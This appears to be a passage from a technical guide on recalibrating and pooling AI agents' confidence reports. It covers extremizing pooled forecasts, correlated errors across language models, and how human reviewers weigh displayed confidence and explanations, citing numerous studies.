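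The joint fit needs a longer record than a map for one source, because the effects of two correlated numbers are hard to separate. Detecting the coding agent's slope of 0.29 took about 420 patches. If the agent's log odds have a correlation of 0.6 with the overseer's, detecting a slope of the same size takes about 420/(1 − 0.6²), or 660. The slope will usually be smaller as well, since the overseer's number already contains part of what the agent's number predicted. With a short record, the overseer can shrink c towards zero or towards its value for similar tasks. Tiwari and colleagues did the latter, giving a forecast source's own record and the overall record equal weight once the source had 50 outcomes. More flexible methods, including decision trees, were not detectably better.

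A table of success rates for every pair of numbers takes even longer to fill. With five levels for the overseer and ten for the agent, it has 50 cells. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total utility lost while learning the best decisions grows with the square root of the number of such cells. This loss is smaller if the chance of success never decreases when either number rises, because the overseer then needs only one cut-off on the agent's number for each level of their own.

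An overseer who goes on to read the agent's explanation should then record a second probability in a separate column, because it may reflect information that neither of the first two numbers does. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's known accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule was right 2.6 percentage points more often than the workers had been. With the weaker Llama model, it was right 1.4 percentage points less often, probably because the workers had read the model's answers and could recognise some of the bad ones.

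Before relying on the formula, the overseer should test it on later cases against their own first probability and the agent's number, each corrected separately. If the formula doesn't beat both, the overseer should use the better of the two alone until the record is longer.

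## Pooling several models' answers and deciding whether to extremize

An overseer can also put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and pool the answers. If five models each give a patch a 70% chance of working, the right credence might be anywhere from 70% to 99%, depending on how much evidence the models share. Extremizing means taking the average of the answers and moving it further from the base rate. There are good theoretical reasons to do this with calibrated forecasts, but tests of whether it helps with AI forecasts have had mixed results.

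### Why the average is too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds an ordinary coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random. Two forecasters each see one flip of it and report the probability that it has two heads. A forecaster who sees heads should report 67%, and one who sees tails should report 0%. If they see separate flips, the possible results are:

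| Flips seen | Reports | Average | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 67%, 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Heads and tails | 67%, 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Tails and tails | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the correct probability is further from the 50% base rate than the average is. But if both forecasters reported 67% after seeing the same flip of heads, the correct probability would be only 67%. The reports are the same either way, so the overseer can't tell from the numbers alone how to pool them.

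In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), Satopää and Ungar credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with proving that any weighted average of calibrated probabilities that sometimes differ is underconfident, meaning too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar extend the result to forecasts of quantities.

A short argument with variances shows why. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, let X₁ to Xₙ be the calibrated forecasts, and let M be their plain average. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with Y equals the forecast's own variance, so

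cov(M, Y) = average of var(Xᵢ)

When forecasts differ, their errors and insights partly cancel in the average, so var(M) is smaller than the average of var(Xᵢ). The best straight-line correction of M is

base rate + s × (M − base rate), where s = cov(M, Y) / var(M)

The slope s is therefore greater than 1, so the correction moves M away from the base rate. If the forecasts are equally variable and every pair has correlation r, then s = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

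Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain the underconfidence of averaged forecasts by double counting. Each forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts it for their own evidence. Averaging their forecasts keeps the full weight of the base rate but dilutes each forecaster's evidence. They quote Baron and colleagues (2014), who wrote that if every forecaster said 60% based on different information, someone who knew this could be much more confident than 60%.

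### Averaging probabilities or log odds

An overseer can average the models' probabilities, or average their log odds and convert the result back into a probability. Averaging log odds is better in theory because independent evidence adds up on that scale.

Suppose that similar patches work 35% of the time, and two calibrated reviewers with independent evidence give a patch 65% and 10%. The 10% is stronger evidence against the patch than the 65% is for it, so Bayes' rule puts the chance of success at 28%, below the base rate. Averaging the probabilities gives 37.5%, slightly above the base rate, so extremizing away from the base rate would raise the estimate further. Averaging the log odds gives 31%, which is below the base rate, and extremizing that by the right amount gives 28%.

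Averaging log odds also gives a careless extreme report a lot of influence. If four models report 70% and one reports 99.9%, averaging the probabilities gives 76%, but averaging the log odds gives 89%. A single report of 100% would make the pooled answer 100% whatever the other models reported. This is another reason to adjust each model's reports based on its track record before pooling them.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs several search agents on each forecasting question. In a test, averaging probabilities instead of log odds made little difference. With the same extremizing factor, the Brier score was 0.1076 for averaged probabilities and 0.1085 for averaged log odds. Without extremizing, averaged probabilities scored 0.1140.

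### How far to move

The formula for overlapping evidence in the previous section divides the sum of n log odds by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between reports among claims with the same outcome. Since the sum is n times the mean, the formula is equivalent to multiplying the mean log odds by

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the extremizing factor for calibrated, equally informative sources when the prior is even. For any other base rate r, the factor applies to the distance from the base rate's log odds:

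logit p = logit r + k × (mean logit − logit r)

The table applies this to five reports of 70%.

| Correlation ρ | Factor k | Pooled, base rate 50% | Pooled, base rate 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 73% | 76% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |

Adding more models helps little when the correlation is high, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.8 and an even prior, a thousand reports of 70% would justify a pooled estimate of only 74%.

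Many published methods extremize by moving forecasts away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. Satopää and Ungar illustrate the problem using the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. An average forecast of 30% is evidence for rain there, so extremizing should raise it, but a method centred on 50% would lower it towards zero.

Extremizing around 50% instead of the base rate can also reverse a judgement about a patch. Suppose the base rate is 35% and five reports, already corrected for each agent's record, all give 42%. If the reports have a correlation of 0.2, extremizing around the base rate gives the correct pooled answer of 55%. Applying the same factor around 50% gives 29%, which is below the base rate even though all five reports are above it.

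### When to move towards the base rate

Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that an overseer should sometimes make the pooled forecast less extreme than the average, which they call anti-extremizing. One reason is that forecasters may share information. Suppose two forecasters start by treating every success rate for an agent, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Each sees two successful patches and gives the next one a 75% chance of succeeding. If they saw four different patches between them, the pooled answer is 83%. If they saw one patch in common, it is 80%, and if they saw the same two, it is 75%.

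In this example, shared information only reduces the need to extremize, but in some of the models that Lichtendahl and colleagues study, it makes anti-extremizing correct. Anti-extremizing can also be correct when one source is much better informed. Suppose reviewer A has all of reviewer B's evidence and more, and A reports 45% and B reports 65% on a patch with a base rate of 35%. The overseer should adopt A's 45%, which is closer to the base rate than the average of 55%. This doesn't contradict the proof that averages are underconfident, because the proof concerns the average over all cases, and the right correction for a particular pair of reports can go the other way.

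The proof also assumes calibrated forecasts, and coding agents are far from calibrated. Suppose the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested each report their average confidence for a new patch: 73%, 77% and 61%. The mean log odds correspond to 71%, and extremizing by a factor of √3 would raise that to 82%. But average reports like these should leave the overseer's estimate near the base rate. Pooling can't remove an error that all the models make in the same direction, and extremizing makes it bigger.

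### How often models make the same mistakes

The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed on most tasks before starting work, and most of those agreements were wrong. Studies of other tasks also find a lot of dependence between models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. One model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of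 the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages show that agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it looks. They aren't values of ρ, however, and models that have little in common can still choose the same tempting wrong option. Shared mistakes also distort the overseer's records if one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

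*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often didn't win the vote.

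Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help holds only for an overseer who already knows which model is best. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote did almost ten points better than a randomly chosen model would on average. An overseer with no record of how the models perform on Colombian law could reasonably use the vote, while one with a good record should use the best model or give the weaker models less weight.

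### Repeated runs and different models

Running one model many times is cheaper than paying for access to several. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much repeated runs help in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2.

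Each error is the sum of the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and a remainder specific to one run. The remainders were almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 across models, so averaging many runs removes most of this part. But the remainders typically accounted for only about 9% of the variance. The other 91% came from the shared error, which averaging does not reduce.

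Across the whole set of questions, two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906. For answers from two different models, it was 0.591. The formula for k also gives the number of independent answers that a group is worth:

| Number of answers | Worth, same model | Worth, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.65 |

Pooling one answer from each of two equally accurate models helps more than pooling thirty answers from one of them. Pooling thirty runs of the same model reduced its typical error by a measured median of only 1.7%. The reduction could have been 74% to 79% if the runs had shared no error.

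Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average of their separate teams. But the mixture was no better than the best of the five, and none of 4,928 mixtures beat the most accurate model in the study by a statistically significant margin. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only models with up to 72 billion parameters and turned off their extended reasoning, so the correlations could be quite different for current commercial models.

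Letting the models discuss their answers made them agree without making them much more accurate. Over three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. On a second set of answers, models that revised their own work without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as models that debated. An overseer who wants to learn from agreement should therefore collect the models' answers before they see each other's work.

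In another test, Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results and asked them whether 1,189 past events had happened. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. After the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three achieved alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

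Independent agreement still helped identify which answers were more reliable. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. This implies that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest.

### Conflicting tests of one factor

Two studies from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater applied the same extremizing factor to AI forecasts and got opposite results. Both used yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. Both multiplied log odds by √3 (about 1.73), a factor Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. Neither adjusted for a base rate, so forecasts moved away from 50%, with 70% becoming 81% and 30% becoming 19%.

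| | Forecast scaled | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Average of ten runs, OpenAI's o3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single run, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |

The second row is from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). One passage there calls the scaled forecast an ensemble mean, but its score before scaling is that of the single run. Averaging ten runs improved the score to 0.1417, but the paper doesn't report the effect of scaling that average. The two studies used different questions, so their starting scores don't show which system was better.

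One possible explanation is that averages need more extremizing than single runs do. The published scores allow a rough check. If V is the variance between runs on the same question, averaging n runs improves the expected Brier score by

V × (1 − 1/n)

In the study by Alur and colleagues, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, which implies a typical scatter of about 7 percentage points between runs. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the scatter was about 11 points.

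If forecasts for different questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation between runs is about 0.95 in the first study and 0.88 in the second. By the formula for s, averaging ten runs then justifies moving the forecasts away from the base rate by a factor of only 1.05 in the first study and 1.12 in the second. A factor of 1.12 might be enough to turn the second study's small loss into a small gain, but neither factor is close to 1.73, so most of the improvement in the first study must have another cause.

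Alur and colleagues think the cause is hedging. They say language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, probably because of how developers train them on human feedback. For example, a model might forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. If o3 hedges and GPT-5.1 doesn't, the same extremizing factor would help one and harm the other. The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the harm, since Yuan and colleagues warned GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging.

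The choice of questions may also affect how much extremizing helps. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27 for the AI system in the first study and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Pools of people with different information should need extremizing, but both results could also partly reflect a set of questions on which confident forecasts happened to do well. If most of the questions in the second study had the answer "no", moving forecasts away from 50% would also have pushed some of them toward the wrong answer.

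Finally, the loss in the second study is small enough that it could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their own method beat the scaled forecasts, but they reported no test comparing the scaled forecasts with the unscaled ones.

The two studies agree more closely on the value of the reasoning behind the forecasts. Alur and colleagues had a supervising model identify disagreements among ten runs and search for facts to settle them. This improved the Brier score to 0.1125, from 0.1140 for the plain average. When the supervising model only picked the forecast it judged best, the score was 0.1191, worse than the average.

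Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This lowered the score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, or to 0.1476 without the reasoning.

### Testing a factor on your own cases

Overseers can use a record of their own forecasts and outcomes to choose the factor, so they don't need to decide between the two studies.

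1. Correct each model's reports for its own record, then average their log odds for each case.
2. Fit logit P(right) = a + b × (mean logit) to the earlier cases. This is Platt scaling applied to the pooled forecast, and b is the extremizing factor.
3. Compare the result on later cases with the plain average, using the difference in Brier score on each case. Yuan and colleagues resampled such differences 10,000 times to see how much they varied by chance.
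4. Repeat the fit if the number of models or runs changes.

The intercept a accounts for the base rate. If the formula for k is right, a will be close to (1 − b) times the base rate's log odds, so the factor will scale distance from the base rate, in log odds, without further adjustment.

An extremizing factor fitted on one set of questions may be too weak or too strong for another. When Alur and colleagues fitted the factor on a different set of forecasting questions, the Brier score improved only to 0.1104, compared with 0.1076 for a fixed factor of √3.

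The comparison needs many cases. Suppose all the pooled forecasts are 70%, and the overseer wants to know whether raising them to 81% would improve the Brier score. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they need about 380 cases if 81% is correct and about 520 if 70% is correct. With a shorter record, the overseer can shrink the extremizing factor towards 1.

Before any outcomes are known, the overseer can also check for noise by asking for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues' figures imply that the sum was typically off by about 22 points for single runs of GPT-5.1. Averaging ten runs reduced the error to about 11 points, while scaling by √3 increased it to about 27. If the sums are far from 100%, the overseer should reduce the noise before extremizing.

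### AI forecasters against professionals

Pooled AI forecasts now do about as well as skilled people on general forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against professionals |
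|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone separately, human professionals still took the top four places. The organisers of ForecastBench had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

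Like Tiwari and colleagues, Alur and colleagues found that combining AI forecasts with a more accurate source can improve on that source. On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, their system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market prices had a score of 0.111. A blend with about one third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either alone.

The Metaculus results also show that pooling without regard to quality can lower the pool's score. In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points per question below the professionals. An overseer who has track records for many models should pool a few of the best instead of all of them.

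## How human reviewers respond to stated confidence

Many organisations leave the final decision on an agent's work to a human reviewer, who sees the agent's stated confidence next to the work. The overseer can display the confidence as the agent stated it, say 80%, and hope that the reviewer learns how far to trust it, or correct it first and display, say, 40%. People can learn a simple correction when feedback is fast and the confidence reports are informative, but those who review AI agents' work often have neither fast feedback nor informative reports.

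### Learning the correction from experience

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how well people mentally correct an AI's stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for a second. They then saw which colour an AI thought had the most dots and how confident it was, judged whether the AI was right, and were immediately told the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness.

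The AI was right half the time in every group, but each group saw a different pattern of confidence. The table gives the median report in each pattern and the participants' accuracy.

| AI's pattern | Report when right | Report when wrong | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
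| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The group with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. The reversed pattern, in which high confidence meant error, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

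Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in log odds. If the AI reports confidence c, the participant's own probability v that it is right is

logit v = b + w × logit c

The intercept b is the participant's baseline trust, and the slope w is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. This is the formula for Platt scaling, so the model describes a person who carries a recalibration map in their head. After each trial, with g equal to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the person adjusts the map:

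new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × logit c

The learning rates α_b and α_w set how much each number changes after one surprise, and they can differ between the AI's successes and its errors.

Suppose a participant starts with baseline trust b and sensitivity w both at 0.6, close to the fitted averages. The overconfident AI reports 90%, the participant gives it an 87% chance of being right, and it is wrong. With the rates fitted for errors in this group (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), that single mistake lowers the participant's estimated chance that a 90% report is right from 87% to 79%, and that a 50% report is right from 65% to 55%. By the last trial, this group's average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9, which means reading a 50% report as a 13% chance of being right.

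In the reversed group, the successful learners ended with a strongly negative slope of −2.15. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence but hadn't learned to invert it. Platt scaling on the same trials would have fitted a negative slope as easily as a positive one.

### Why reviewers at work have a harder job

The AI's confidence reports in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The bell curves of log odds for right and wrong answers were four standard deviations apart, and an ideal observer would have judged the AI correctly on 97% of trials. For the coding agent with an AUROC of 0.58, the equivalent distance is 0.29 standard deviations. If half its patches worked, someone who knew exactly how its reports differed between working and failing patches, but had no other evidence, would judge only 56% of the patches correctly.

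Fifty outcomes would also be too few to learn those habits, since even a fitted map needs several hundred. A reviewer who feels they have "got to know" such an agent after a few dozen patches has probably learned at most its success rate.

Participants also got feedback on every trial within seconds. A reviewer may not learn until months later that a merged patch was faulty, and may never find out whether a rejected one would have worked. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Their participants worked with one AI on one task, and had no evidence of their own to combine with its confidence. A reviewer who has read the patch must also judge how much the agent's evidence overlaps with their own, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment failed to do.

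Reviewers who work with several AI systems face another difficulty, because one system's 90% may not mean the same as another's. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents built by different people. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine, for example, one agent wrongly said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly said nitrogen with 87%.

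The teams learned which agents to believe. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right AI answer rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But the confidence scores seem to have contributed little. An experienced player reviewed recordings of the games and noted the basis for each decision. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' own knowledge. The 52.3% figure comes from few cases, since teams relied on the scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and the questions that players knew something about may also have been easier.

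The overseer should therefore correct the stated confidence before showing it to the reviewer. A fitted correction can put several agents on one scale from the reviewer's first day. The overseer can also replace it when a new model version arrives, whereas reviewers who made their own corrections would each have to unlearn their old habits case by case.

### What readers infer from an explanation

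Reviewers form an impression of an agent's confidence from its prose, even when its stated number is hidden. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate that impression is. In the experiments, 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

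| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Readers sensibly gave lower estimates for "not sure" than for "sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations, typically about 60 to 120 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I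 am not sure that the answer is [A]."

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved. Participants had also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and their answers were no more accurate in the matched cases. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept it.

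A better estimate of the chance of error is useful only to a reviewer who can do something about the error. If a reviewer can't judge a patch unaided, a displayed 30% chance of error should come with a suggested next step, such as running a particular test or asking a colleague who knows that part of the code.

### A probability or an explanation

If longer explanations inflate trust, an overseer might prefer to show only a probability. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two approaches on abstract visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. University students each worked through ten problems with an AI that got four wrong. A student "recovered" from an error by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct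 one.

| Task and display | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 errors, while people who read an explanation recovered from 13 of 80. Each condition had 20 participants, and the test across all four AI displays fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, but a specialised image network called DCNet supplied the probabilities, so DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

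The logic questions gave the opposite result, and there the differences between displays were significant. People who read explanations were right more often than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. People who saw probabilities did slightly worse than those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%).

Cohen and colleagues changed the task, the model and the type of explanation together, so they can't say which change caused the reversal. One plausible cause is the quality of the probabilities. DCNet often spread its probability over several options, but the language model ChatGPT-5, which answered the logic questions, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The probabilities were uncorrected, and a high probability on a wrong answer doesn't alert readers to the error. The other likely cause is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text, but they have to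 translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes.

An explanation that readers can't easily check may make them more confident without making them more accurate. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation then left accuracy almost unchanged, at 49%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

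Code reviewers can check an explanation if it points to something they can inspect, such as a changed line or a test result. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, since the explanations weren't randomly assigned. Players also tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording close to the question's, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was correct. An agent could therefore win trust by quoting a lot of code it doesn't understand.

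### The record on similar cases

Vendors tend to publish a system's overall accuracy, which is easier to display than a probability for each case. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall accuracy with two more specific signals. The study's 272 participants used census data to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, with or without help from a statistical model that was right 80% of the time.

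One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Another saw a base rate, which was how often the model had been right about similar people. To define "similar", the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes, so that each branch grouped people on whom the model did about equally well.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
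| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The evidence that a record on similar cases beats overall accuracy is weak, because those two groups differ by 1.9 points and the standard error for a comparison between groups of this size is about 1.7 points.

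Showing people the system's record on similar cases or its confidence helped when the figure was accurate and did harm when it wasn't. Of the eight wrong predictions each participant saw, four had an appropriately low figure and four had a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the record had 45% lower odds of following the errors with a low figure, but 88% higher odds of following those with a high figure. For people who saw the system's confidence, the odds were 39% lower and 179% higher. The differences between the two signals weren't statistically significant.

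*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, retells the study for clinicians and describes the AI's record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. In those cases, seeing the record made people more likely to follow the AI than seeing no figure, though perhaps less likely than seeing the AI's confidence did.

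An overseer can use both signals by fitting a separate recalibration map to each kind of task. The reviewer still needs to know that some errors will come with high stated confidence.

### Displays that exaggerate on purpose

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) challenges the assumption made so far that the displayed confidence should be accurate. If people give an AI's advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might lead them to give it the right weight.

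Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch has a 40% chance of being correct, an agent with independent evidence says 70%, and the prior is 50%. Adding the log odds gives 61%. A reviewer who gives the agent's estimate half its proper weight gets about 50%. If the screen shows 84% instead of 70%, the same reviewer gets about 61%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues worked out how much to exaggerate from data on how people use advice. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, detected sarcasm and guessed incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. (The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants.) People changed their answers about half the time. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a new display. If A is the log odds of the advice, the confidence shown in the recommended answer is

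1 / (1 + exp(−(α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is unchanged. A larger α widens the differences between cases, and β sets the lowest value the display can show, which is 73% when β = 1.

In new experiments with about 50 people per task, the exaggerated display raised final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the pooled data from both countries (p = 0.009).

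The conditions favoured exaggeration because the advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, by 26 points on paintings and by 5 to 17 points on the others, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had no chance to notice that the numbers were too high. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants did get feedback, and they largely adjusted to an overconfident AI within 50 trials. A reviewer who had learned to give the agent full weight and then saw the inflated 84% would end up at 78%, when the correct answer is 61%.

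A later test by Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, is sometimes favourable to the idea but measures something else. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

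With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. The researchers adjusted forecasts in the opposite direction before displaying them, so they would show a forecast of 79% as roughly 90%.

Participants saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, or saw repayment forecasts and rated how likely they were to approve a loan. Calibrating the forecasts barely changed how closely people's actions followed them, perhaps because the uncalibrated forecasts were only 6 to 9 points off. Adding the distortion to the calibrated forecasts made people follow them significantly more closely. People can follow a forecast closely and still decide badly, though, and Nizri and colleagues didn't report whether the decisions improved.

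Neither study makes a good case for showing reviewers exaggerated confidence from coding agents, whose stated confidence is already far too high. Exaggerating is also less honest. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users, and they say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. A reviewer who copies an exaggerated "84% likely to work" into a release note passes a false number to people whose responses to such numbers nobody has modelled. A reviewer who discovers the exaggeration has good reason to distrust every later number, including the accurate ones.

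An overseer who thinks reviewers underweight the agent can address this openly by showing the joint formula's result for the two judgements and labelling it a combined estimate.

### What to show, and when

As the joint formula requires, the reviewer should first write down a probability for the patch without seeing the agent's number or explanation.

Committing to an answer first has a drawback, because people defend their answers. In the three-stage experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36% of the time when they were most confident. In the trivia tournaments, when a team's wrong answer matched one of the two agents' answers, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer in 64.5% of cases. Where mistakes do little harm, the overseer may decide that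 the extra step isn't worth it.

The reviewer should see one corrected probability and the record behind it, for example "41%: of 120 similar patches with reports this high, 49 worked." With the count, the reviewer can see how much evidence there is and that even patches with a high probability sometimes fail. The agent's own figure, say 80%, should appear only in the log, because a reviewer who sees both numbers may settle somewhere between them. If the agent's reports haven't been shown to separate good patches from bad ones, the screen should give only the success rate for similar patches. It should also give only that rate for a new model version, with a note that the record comes from the old one.

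The explanation can come last and should be short. It is most useful as a list of things to check: the lines that changed, the tests that ran, and what the agent assumed without testing. None of these experiments compared different orders for the number and the explanation, so putting the number first is a judgement, based on the risk that reviewers will form an opinion from fluent prose before they consider the record.

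When the outcome is known, the reviewer should see it next to their own first estimate and the displayed estimate. Feedback of this kind allowed Li and Steyvers's participants to learn, and it shows reviewers where their own judgement helps.

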